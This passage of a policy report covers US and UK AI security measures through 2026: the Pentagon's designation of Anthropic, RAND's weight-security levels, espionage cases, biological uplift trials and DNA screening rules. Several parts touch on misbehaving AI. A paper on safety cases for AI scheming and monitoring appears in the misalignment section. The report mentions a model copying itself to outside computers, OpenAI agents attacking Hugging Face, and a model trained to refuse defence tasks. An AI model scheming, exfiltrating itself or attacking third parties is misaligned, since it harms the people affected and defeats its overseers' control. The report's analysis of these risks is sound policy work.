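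Hegseth made this formal on 3 March. His department then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains why the company's two lawsuits ended differently. Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that this definition did not describe a company that openly enforced the terms of its contract.

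The other statute covers "any person" who may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one that Anthropic fitted this definition, whatever its motives, because it had trained Claude to refuse certain tasks. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reason to worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought "manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive acts, like the sabotage listed alongside it in the statute.

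The Pentagon's worry was reasonable, since an army needs to know what its equipment will do. But it could have bought from another supplier without declaring Anthropic a risk. The majority's reading also covers a great deal of ordinary business. A software company that can cut off non-paying customers, for instance, might count as a supply chain risk. The most important consequence for AI safety is that a developer can now be excluded from defence work because of limits it trains into its model.

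The courts also disagreed about whether the government had punished Anthropic for its opinions. The California judge found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its public statements on AI policy, while the appeals court attributed the government's actions to the failed contract talks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) cites this disagreement as one reason the full appeals court might rehear the case. On 18 November, the government asked the court not to do so (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) expected a rehearing because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

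Safety advocates' use of the security framing probably had little to do with the exclusion. The Pentagon was enforcing its own terms on a supplier under existing procurement laws. The framing has a somewhat stronger link to the June suspension, because advocates and lawyers had pointed to export law as a way to control models. But officials had already sent similar letters to chip companies and did not need anyone to suggest the method.

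### What testing gained and lost

The clearest gain in 2026 was that a cabinet secretary and the director of the NSA, both far more senior than CAISI's staff, now had formal responsibility for frontier AI. The NSA also knows far more than a standards agency about how states attack computer networks. If its experts find that a model can break into a power grid, their warning will probably reach the president quickly.

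The gain in access was smaller than it appears from the order. CAISI already had agreements with five developers, had tested unreleased models, and had NSA experts in its taskforce. Developers did, however, feel more pressure to cooperate. Anthropic promised its pre-release reviews after the government had restricted its models. On 26 June, another developer gave its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and called this a short-term step while officials developed the framework. An unwritten request is a weak safeguard because officials can apply it inconsistently.

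The main loss was public evidence. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter favours executive discretion and secrecy over consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. His criticism fits what happened to CAISI's reports, although rivalry between officials and the feud with Anthropic also contributed. Secrecy also harms security, because outside researchers can catch faults in a test only if they can see how it works. For example, Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, pointed out that a test can record a correctly booked flight as a success and miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

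Only some results need to stay secret, such as working attack code or the details of an unpatched flaw. The 2024 reports on Claude and o1 gave scores on hacking challenges without explaining how to attack a real system. The NSA could publish similar summaries once developers have released their models, and keep the test questions classified.

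## Protecting model weights from theft

Tests and usage limits work only while a developer controls its model. Once a thief runs stolen weights on other computers, the developer can't monitor requests, refuse them or cut the user off. Removing the built-in safeguards takes far less money and skill than training a new model, according to *Public Safety*, a chapter of a 2024 report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecoms agency.

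Stealing model weights also gets around chip export controls. The controls make it hard to train a frontier model in China, but a thief doesn't need to train one. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. The controls would still limit how widely a thief could use the model, because serving millions of people takes many chips.

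Securing the weights does not protect against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. To counter it, the developer has to spot suspicious patterns of questions and limit how many one account can ask. The result of distillation is an imitation, and the rival still needs chips to train it, so export controls remain an obstacle.

### RAND's five security levels

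Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and four colleagues wrote the RAND report after interviewing about 30 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government specialists. They identified 38 ways an attacker could get to the weights. Some use software flaws or stolen passwords, while others involve suppliers, break-ins or bribed employees. Strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another, so a company with excellent software security could still lose its weights to a disloyal engineer.

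RAND defines its five levels by the attackers they should stop. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attack it should stop | Typical attackers | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Moderate or untargeted professional efforts | Skilled individual hackers | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
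| SL3 | Attacks by crime syndicates or insiders | Criminal hacker groups, disgruntled employees | Access through restricted software, sweeps for hidden devices |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The same states, on the few targets they value most | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of defence |

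The report recommends eight urgent steps and judges most of them feasible within about a year. Companies should make a specific plan to prevent weight theft, keep all copies on a few monitored systems, and reduce the number of people with access. They should also harden the software those people use, watch for insider threats, build several layers of defence, and hire outsiders to attack those defences. The eighth and hardest step is confidential computing, which protects the weights even while a chip is using them.

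The limits on outgoing data work because frontier weights take up terabytes, while written answers take up very little. In a hypothetical case, copying 2 terabytes of weights at 1 gigabyte per second would take about 33 minutes. If the hardware allowed only 1 megabyte per second, it would take about 23 days, giving guards much more time to notice. The same limit would hinder a model that tried to copy itself to outside computers, so it could also help against loss of control.

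Some of the experts thought these limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. They were just as divided about SL4 and SL5 more broadly. Some believed SL3 would keep out any attacker, and others believed no system could seriously hinder a leading state's best hackers.

RAND concluded that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states. It thought that the necessary measures might take five years to develop and that SL5 would probably require help from the national security community.

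### Measures by governments

The US and British governments both took up the idea, but most of their measures were voluntary, short-lived or binding only on government agencies.

| Measure | What it provided on security | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Developers report who holds the weights of very large models and how they protect them | Binding on developers, lapsed in January 2025 |
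| British guidance, October 2023 and January 2025 | Good practice for developers | Voluntary |
| National Security Memorandum on AI, October 2024 | Counterintelligence help and closer scrutiny of foreign investment | Binding on agencies, lapsed in June 2026 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Licences for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models | Binding on paper, unenforced from May 2025, ended in November 2026 |
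| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Agencies work with developers against hackers and insiders | A recommendation without legal force |
| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, June 2026 | Agencies help companies secure models and data centres | Binding on agencies, voluntary for companies |

The 2024 memorandum rested on the argument, as CSIS puts it, that it made little sense for the country to spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on frontier models if China could steal them cheaply. The memorandum covered "critical technical artifacts", meaning property that would make it much cheaper to recreate, obtain or use powerful AI. Model weights fit that description. The committee that reviews foreign investments in American companies had to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to such artifacts. The memorandum also required a review of intelligence priorities and a list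 of weak points in the AI supply chain, but the deadlines given in the full text in AGORA fell after Biden left office.

The Diffusion Rule's export licensing requirement for model weights was poorly suited to preventing theft, because spies would ignore it. It mainly concerned companies that wanted to run their own models in data centres abroad, where the rule's security conditions might have made theft harder. The Trump administration never enforced the rule's main requirements, so the control probably protected few weights, if any.

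The British government relied on advice to developers. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, it recommended that frontier developers secure model weights, among other practices. In January 2025 it published a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI.

President Trump's 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials until 3 October to develop partnerships with willing companies. Besides sharing intelligence and vetting staff, the agencies may stage mock attacks, help protect data centres and give AI companies technical support similar to what defence contractors receive. They may also fund or join security research that the White House says "the private sector cannot undertake alone". The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that companies need not take part.

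The memorandum also covers "malicious distillation attacks". The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* presented this as protection from China, although the memorandum's public text does not name the country.

Government help can create a new target for hackers. The Congressional Research Service warned that Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on model testing, could do this by gathering sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems.

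### The level developers have reached

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier AI companies at roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, a level that should stop criminals and insiders but not states. Anthropic took a similar public position in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard, which covered criminal hackers but excluded the most capable state attackers. Anthropic's ASL numbers do not match RAND's SL numbers.

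Anthropic also promised in its policy that a later standard, ASL-4, would prevent theft by states. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critical review of company safety plans, compares ASL-4 to SL5. According to the review, Anthropic was the only company that said it wanted protection against states, but it did not seem on track to have that protection by the time AI greatly accelerated AI research. Google DeepMind's plans went no higher than SL4. Anthropic has since replaced that version of its policy.

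Promises to protect model weights are common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found them in 11 published company policies. Only nine policies set capability thresholds, the points at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger protection.

Independent checks are much weaker. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. It credited Anthropic with committing to third-party audits, but that commitment is little evidence of what an auditor would find. The SL3 estimate is therefore an outside judgement about the whole industry, and individual companies may be well above or below it.

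Companies have a good reason not to publish detailed accounts of their defences, because these would help attackers. But an auditor could still inspect a company in private and publish only the security level it has reached.

### Leaks and espionage cases

RAND counts one certain case and one arguable case of a powerful model having already leaked, citing reports on models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Nobody could recall the copies once they were online.

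Many of the known incidents at leading American companies involved ideas or access to models rather than the weights. In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained details of its technology. In March 2024 federal prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

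In April 2026, on the day Anthropic began its restricted release of Mythos Preview, an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to the model through a contractor's account. The incident was embarrassing but less serious than losing the weights would have been, because a developer can cut off unauthorised users while it still controls the model.

In the most publicised case, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer that October with trying to record conversations secretly, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's security team had found a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. The company dismissed the engineer and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, as quoted in The Western Journal's *Saudi National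 Caught by FBI Hiding Bug in Toilet Paper*.

FBI Director Kash Patel linked the arrest to national security. The engineer's lawyer replied that prosecutors had not accused his client of stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign state, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. On the public evidence, this is a case of alleged eavesdropping that may not involve a foreign state.

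Unlike terabytes of model weights, the methods for building better models can be stolen by recording a conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that someone can pass on some of it in a brief conversation or learn it from a glimpse of a screen. Isolating a server does little to prevent such leaks.

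A case outside the AI companies shows how simple the methods can be. Prosecutors say a Russian agent photographed employees' laptop screens in a coffee shop near a Palo Alto technology and defence company (Los Angeles Times, *Russian spy stalked, photographed Silicon Valley tech defense company workers, feds say*, 2026). He was allegedly interested in the company's work for Ukraine.

AI companies now train their staff to expect such approaches. Mint describes an OpenAI scenario in which a friendly stranger with a child at a playground turns out to be a spy. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings. The companies also worry about each other. OpenAI and Apple have been in court over claims that departing employees took confidential files to their new jobs.

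### What government attention added

Companies would have guarded their weights without any talk of national security, because a model that costs $100 million to train loses much of its value if a competitor can run a copy. In October 2023 OpenAI wrote that it was "continuing to invest" in protecting unreleased weights from hackers and insiders, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. The British summit may have prompted the statement, but the word "continuing" suggests that the work had begun earlier.

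The recorder found at OpenAI supports the same conclusion. The company discovered it in a sweep of its own offices, a precaution RAND lists under SL3, and then called the FBI. The government contributed the power to investigate and arrest.

But a company acting in its own interest will probably spend too little on defence against states. Much of the harm from a stolen model could fall on other people, for example if criminals used it to attack hospitals. Strong security also slows research. The critical review of company plans argues that even a safety-focused company should not adopt SL5 alone, partly because it is under time pressure from less careful competitors.

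A government could solve this problem by requiring the same level of security from every frontier developer or by paying for the extra protection. None of the measures in the table did either. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5, and the first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out requirements for AI data centres. Both show that the technical work has continued, but no developer is required to meet the proposed standard.

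The security framing probably made little difference to protections up to SL3. The framing's most visible result is the SL scale, which gives companies and officials a common way to say which attackers a system should stop. RAND noted that commercial discussions often leave out hostile states, and that general cybersecurity frameworks let each organisation set its own requirements. Without a scale built around state attackers, a company could more easily have called its security strong without saying which attackers it could stop. The government could make a much larger difference at SL4 and SL5, because intelligence agencies know how other states attack, but there is little public evidence that it has done so yet.

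### Who gets access

Tighter security can leave a few companies and officials in control of who studies or uses the best models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, observes that AI companies already decide who gets access case by case, while governments try to regain some control. Outside researchers are particularly affected, because some studies of how a model works internally require access to its weights.

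NTIA, the telecoms agency that described how users can strip safeguards, concluded in 2024 that there was too little evidence to justify restricting openly published weights. It warned that banning their publication would also make such evidence harder to gather.

Supporters of strong security can reply that it limits copying more than use. Under "structured access", one of the options in NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, rules determine who may run a model, adjust it or build it into other products. RAND thinks most work with weights does not require unrestricted read access to all of them, so a company could let approved researchers run experiments through an interface that makes copying difficult. RAND's levels do not apply to models with published weights, because there is no longer anything to steal.

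This reply is convincing only if companies give researchers that access. Companies can cite security as a respectable reason to refuse, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a refusal protects the weights or the company's reputation.

The benefit of guarding a particular model also shrinks as others catch up. If CAISI was right that DeepSeek trailed the best American models by about eight months in May 2026, stealing the best model would have saved DeepSeek roughly that much time.

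Security measures can also keep out people the companies need. China supplies much of the world's top AI talent, and some Trump administration officials regard Chinese employees at American AI companies as a security weakness. RAND's advice to give fewer people access to the weights applies to employees of any nationality. Some of its experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

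## Biological and chemical misuse

One reason to guard model weights is that a model without safeguards might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The federal government continued to take this risk seriously after the change of president, and in November 2026 the Trump administration issued the strictest federal rules yet on buying synthetic DNA. The rules apply to researchers and DNA suppliers but not to AI developers.

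### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift is the amount by which a model increases a person's chance of causing harm. Researchers usually compare people who have a model with similar people who have only the internet, because textbooks and videos are open to everyone. They often report the result as a ratio:

Risk ratio = P(success with the model) / P(success with the internet alone)

A ratio of 1 means no uplift. If 2 in 100 people succeed with the internet and 3 in 100 with a model, the ratio is 1.5, although only one more person in 100 succeeds.

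The cheapest method is to give a model difficult questions and compare its score with that of experts, without involving novices. UK AISI reported in May 2024 that several models answered more than 600 chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. By June 2026, AI systems were outperforming PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. But a beginner may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer, and these tests don't measure manual skill.

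Other studies test how well novices do computer-based tasks when given a model. In *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026), participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not using the models' full capabilities. About 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

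These results are worrying, but they all come from work done on computers. Studies in real laboratories had been rare, short or limited to about ten people.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

In February 2026, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the largest randomised trial of the question so far. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The developers' safety filters were switched off.

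The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory between June and August 2025. They worked alone, using a harmless virus, on five tasks that represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 people without them (6.6 percent). A difference of one person is no evidence that models help or hinder. The group with models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent without models. They also got further through the work, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

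Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks after the trial. They estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. They put the chance of some benefit at about 85 percent. This analysis deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report, because they chose it after seeing how few people had finished.

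The trial was too small to detect an effect reliably, given how few participants completed the core tasks. Its planners had expected about 19 percent of the internet group to complete them, nearly three times the actual figure. Even if models had doubled the odds of completion, a trial like this would have missed the effect about 64 percent of the time. Active Site, which ran the trial, concedes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have swung the main result.

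What held the novices back matters for predicting how newer models would do. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that watching a technique teaches something text does not. But the models also made many mistakes, especially when participants had to choose DNA fragments and materials. A later transcript analysis by SecureBio and RAND, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, found that models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. Better models could fix these mistakes much sooner than they could replace bench practice.

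Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial was easier than a real attempt because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, but they had only eight weeks and models from mid-2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity donor, both contributed funding. Developers might prefer a low estimate and a biosecurity donor might prefer a high one, but neither funder had authority over the design.

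Developers meanwhile kept treating the risk as serious. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

The trial does not contradict these judgements. It studied beginners, while Anthropic's warning was about people with money and expertise, and Mythos 5 came out about a year after the models in the trial. The trial also tested for a detectable effect, whereas several developers had added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule one out. The trial does not rule one out either, because its interval reaches 2.62.

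### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Scientists can order custom DNA online from suppliers that make it. A supplier that screens orders first compares each one with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it checks the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Screening works whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot or a textbook.

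Nucleic acid screening began long before the debate about chatbots. Suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts.

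Executive Order 14110 strengthened DNA synthesis screening. Under the order, the White House science office, OSTP, issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in April 2024. The framework made screening a condition of federal funding for life science research and presented this as a way to "manage the risks of AI". The order also called for a report on AI and biological risk. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO Screening DNA Synthesis and Biorisk* asked whether that report would draw on life scientists as well as weapons experts, and whether it would consider the medical benefits of biological data alongside national security.

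President Trump's Executive Order 14292 of 5 May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), gave a different reason for screening. It mainly concerns "gain-of-function" research, which makes pathogens more dangerous or transmissible. It accuses the Biden administration of recklessly funding research in China and refers to COVID-19. It does not mention AI, but it required OSTP to revise or replace the 2024 framework within 90 days and to add penalties. It also called for a strategy within 180 days to extend screening to research without federal funding, including a proposal for any legislation needed.

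The AI Action Plan of July 2025 again addressed AI and biosecurity together. It warned that AI could open new routes to harmful pathogens and recommended that institutions with federal research funding use only suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids that screen orders and verify customers. It called for enforcement instead of voluntary promises and proposed that suppliers share data to catch malicious customers who go from one company to another.

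OSTP then missed its August deadline by 15 months. Meanwhile, it was unclear whether the 2024 framework still applied. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* says Trump's order cancelled the requirements. Yet in October 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) warned companies that from 13 October they would have to look for sequences with dangerous functions, as well as those resembling known threats, and that the promised guidance had not appeared.

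The replacement, known as NSTM-6, finally came on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out the main duties:

- Recipients of federal life science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with software that NIST has verified. They also have to check who is buying, tell the authorities about suspicious orders and store their records for eight years or more.
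- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

Biosecurity experts mostly welcomed the policy but found large gaps in it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarizes their reactions for Chinese readers, drawing on reporting by the journal Science. Drew Endy of Stanford thought the move from voluntary screening to verification was real progress, but doubted that NIST would have enough money to do it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worried that buyers could evade a rule based on the length of an order. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that laboratories already own many machines the policy does not cover, and that people can alter a pathogen without ordering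 DNA.

The biggest gap is that privately funded laboratories and companies are exempt. A supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that companies that skip screening may win the order, and he asks Congress for binding rules. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, had introduced such a bill in January 2026. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, it would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers.

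Foreign suppliers are a further problem. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that China has about a third of the world's DNA synthesis providers, and recommends putting screening on the agenda of US-China talks on AI. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American customers.

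The policy's success will depend on how many suppliers take part and how well they screen. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) says that by 2030 Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Sentinel Bio also wants DNA to remain cheap and easy to buy for honest customers.

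### Testing models for weapons knowledge

The government could also try to make models themselves less useful to attackers. Biden's 2024 memorandum made the Commerce Department the lead on unclassified tests for biological and chemical risks, and the Energy Department the lead on nuclear risks (full text in AGORA).

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that looks after the US nuclear arsenal, went furthest in working with a developer. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that the two had built a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear matters into worrying and harmless ones. Anthropic reported 96 percent accuracy in early tests and began using the classifier on conversations with Claude. Much of what makes a nuclear question worrying is secret, so the company probably could not have built as good a classifier alone. This is one of the clearest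 cases of a security agency contributing knowledge that a civilian body or a company lacked, though the classifier did not cover biology or chemistry.

UK AISI tested models for biological and chemical risks from its early days. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it cited AI help with chemical and biological weapons as an example of the security risks the institute would focus on.

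By December 2026, the main measures stood as follows.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OSTP framework of April 2024 | Recipients of federal life science funding | Replaced in November 2026 |
| Executive Order 14292, May 2025 | Federal agencies, and researchers through their funding terms | In force |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Nobody | A recommendation, which NSTM-6 partly carries out |
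| NSTM-6, November 2026 | Recipients of federal life science funding and their suppliers | Issued, with full force from October 2027 |
| Senate and House screening bills | Suppliers, with or without federally funded customers | Not passed |
| US and British tests of models | Nobody | Voluntary |

Chemical weapons are nearly absent from this list. DNA screening does nothing to prevent their use, and there is far less public evidence on chemical uplift than on biological uplift.

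### Why officials kept listening

Governments had planned for biological attacks for decades before chatbots became a concern. NTI's *Executive order on safety and security in biological research holds promise* called Trump's 2025 order part of "a longstanding bipartisan tradition". Officials already accepted that such attacks were possible, so advocates only had to persuade them that AI might make attacks more likely. Agencies were also ready to act. The health department had issued screening guidance since 2010, and NIST could verify software.

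Biological and chemical misuse also involves a human adversary, so it fits a national security framing much more easily than a model that escapes its developers' control does. Cotton promoted his bill as a way to screen for "bad actors or dangerous pathogens". Mahmood, writing for a think tank close to Trump, argued that defending against an engineered virus would probably cost far more than making one, and asked for plans to deal with an AI-enabled attack.

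Many Republicans blamed risky research for COVID-19, so tighter control of laboratories appealed to them even if they cared little about AI. But NTI warned that the order also threatened research that protects people from disease. Safety advocates adapted to the new politics. ARI's *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) commended the administration for recognizing that new legislation was needed and urged it to approach Congress sooner.

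Cost may matter more than any of these, because it is easier for an AI company to support a rule that binds another industry. DNA suppliers and their customers bear the burden of screening, which costs AI developers almost nothing. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. The other signatories included life scientists, security experts and former White House officials, according to GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

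The large DNA suppliers wanted the rule too, because it would stop less careful competitors from undercutting them. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that companies meeting American standards would gain a competitive advantage. Hopkins lists industry support among the reasons for the policy's momentum, but warns that companies could capture the regulator. Biden's reporting requirement also covered biological risk, but it applied to AI companies, and Trump ended it.

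### What the AI argument added

People who regard biological misuse as the framing's clearest success can cite screening, which fared better than most other parts of Biden's AI order. Screening was voluntary until the order led to a funding condition, which the next administration replaced with a stricter one.

There is also a strong case that biodefence officials would have introduced screening requirements without the AI argument. Suppliers and the government had been working on screening for more than a decade, and the 2025 order called for stricter screening without mentioning AI, which suggests that the policy did not need the AI argument to survive. This does not settle who deserves credit for the 2024 framework, though, because OSTP had a framework to revise in 2025 partly as a result of the earlier AI order.

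The AI argument deserves somewhat more credit because of the delay. ChinaTalk wrote in September 2026 that biosecurity "largely fell off their radar" after Trump's order, and that interest revived after the Fable dispute and a summer incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. NSTM-6 followed within two months of that article and five months after the open letter. Officials may already have been close to finishing it, so the timing is weak evidence. The most likely effect of the AI argument is that federal funding came with a screening condition a few years earlier than it otherwise would have, and that OSTP had more reason to finish the new version.

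Critics can also say that the focus on biology went further than the evidence supported. Biden signed his order more than two years before the first large laboratory trial appeared, and it found no clear effect from models on whether novices finished the work. This criticism is weaker against screening, which would be worth having even if models gave no uplift, because people can misuse DNA without AI. The extra spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness that Gronvall prefers would also be useful without uplift, since both would help in a natural pandemic. The case for restricting who may use a model for biology depends much more on uplift, and such restrictions can get in the way of honest researchers.

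The argument that AI could help with biological or chemical weapons had the least effect on policy specific to AI. By December 2026, no federal law required developers to test their models for this risk or to report the results of such tests to the government.

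## Misalignment research in the US and UK governments

Critics expected the security framing to push misalignment off the government agenda, because misalignment involves no enemy for security agencies to counter. The US and British testing institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in the first half of 2025, so their work since then can be used to test this prediction.

### What existed by the end of 2024

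UK AISI had a stronger programme than its US counterpart. The government founded it in November 2023 to study subjects including loss of control, misuse, harm to society and weak safeguards. The task force that became the institute had started with £100 million. In May 2024 the institute published test results in which models working as agents completed simple software tasks but failed at longer ones. These results are relevant to loss of control because a model that can't carry out a plan lasting several hours is unlikely to evade its operators for long.

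UK AISI also worked on how to show that a model is under control. In November 2024 it contributed to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a paper led by Apollo Research, a London group that tests models for deception. A model schemes when it hides its aims from the people overseeing it. The paper suggests that a developer could argue that its model is unable to scheme, that the model could scheme but not do serious harm that way, or that monitoring and limited permissions would stop the model even if it tried. The monitoring argument will matter more as models improve, because it does not depend on the models being weak.

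The institute's early grants went to topics other than misalignment. An £8.5 million fund, announced in May 2024, was for research on how society could cope with dangers such as deepfakes.

US AISI produced less misalignment research. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had founded a research group on alignment, the problem of making models pursue the aims people intend. But the institute's main draft guidance, from July 2024, was about misuse, and its two reports on American models mostly covered biology and hacking. Only the tasks on improving other AI models came close to addressing loss of control, because a model that is good at AI research might help develop its successors faster than people can check them. NIST (2024) described the institute's job as testing and guidelines that would "help accelerate safe AI innovation".

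Meyer traces both institutes to worries in late 2023 that ranged from bias against minorities to threats to civilisation. The word "safety" covered all these worries, which became a problem for researchers working on misalignment.

### The research agreement of March 2025

NIST had also set up a consortium of more than 280 organisations to develop AI guidelines and standards. Members sign a research agreement and contribute their expertise. In its 2023 call for members, NIST asked for skills such as "responsible AI" and the measurement of AI systems.

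*Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, EMEA Tribune's reprint of a Wired report, describes the new version of the agreement that NIST issued in March 2025. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and asked them to give priority to "reducing ideological bias". It also cut the passages on authenticating and labelling AI-generated content, and asked one working group for testing tools "to expand America's global AI position".

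Little of this looks like the work of security officials. An intelligence agency has no special interest in ideological bias, whereas the 2024 Republican platform accused Biden's AI order of imposing left-wing ideas. The new agreement seems to have dropped "AI safety" because the term appeared next to fairness, not because anyone had considered misalignment and decided against studying it.

Other evidence from those months also suggests that the word "safety" was itself the problem. Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris summit in February that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, planned to reintroduce a bill that would rename US AISI the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, a name with neither "safety" nor "security" in it. A former Commerce Department official told Axios that being "allergic" to the word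 "safety" might do no harm at first but would become dangerous as the government lost track of what the most powerful models could do.

Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* suggests that the term "safety" met resistance because, for some people, it had grown to include emotional harm, an issue that divides the parties. The article adds that English speakers use "safety" for things that may fail by themselves, such as aircraft, and "security" where they fear an attack. Misalignment is a safety problem by that usage, so anyone who wanted to keep working on it in Washington needed another name.

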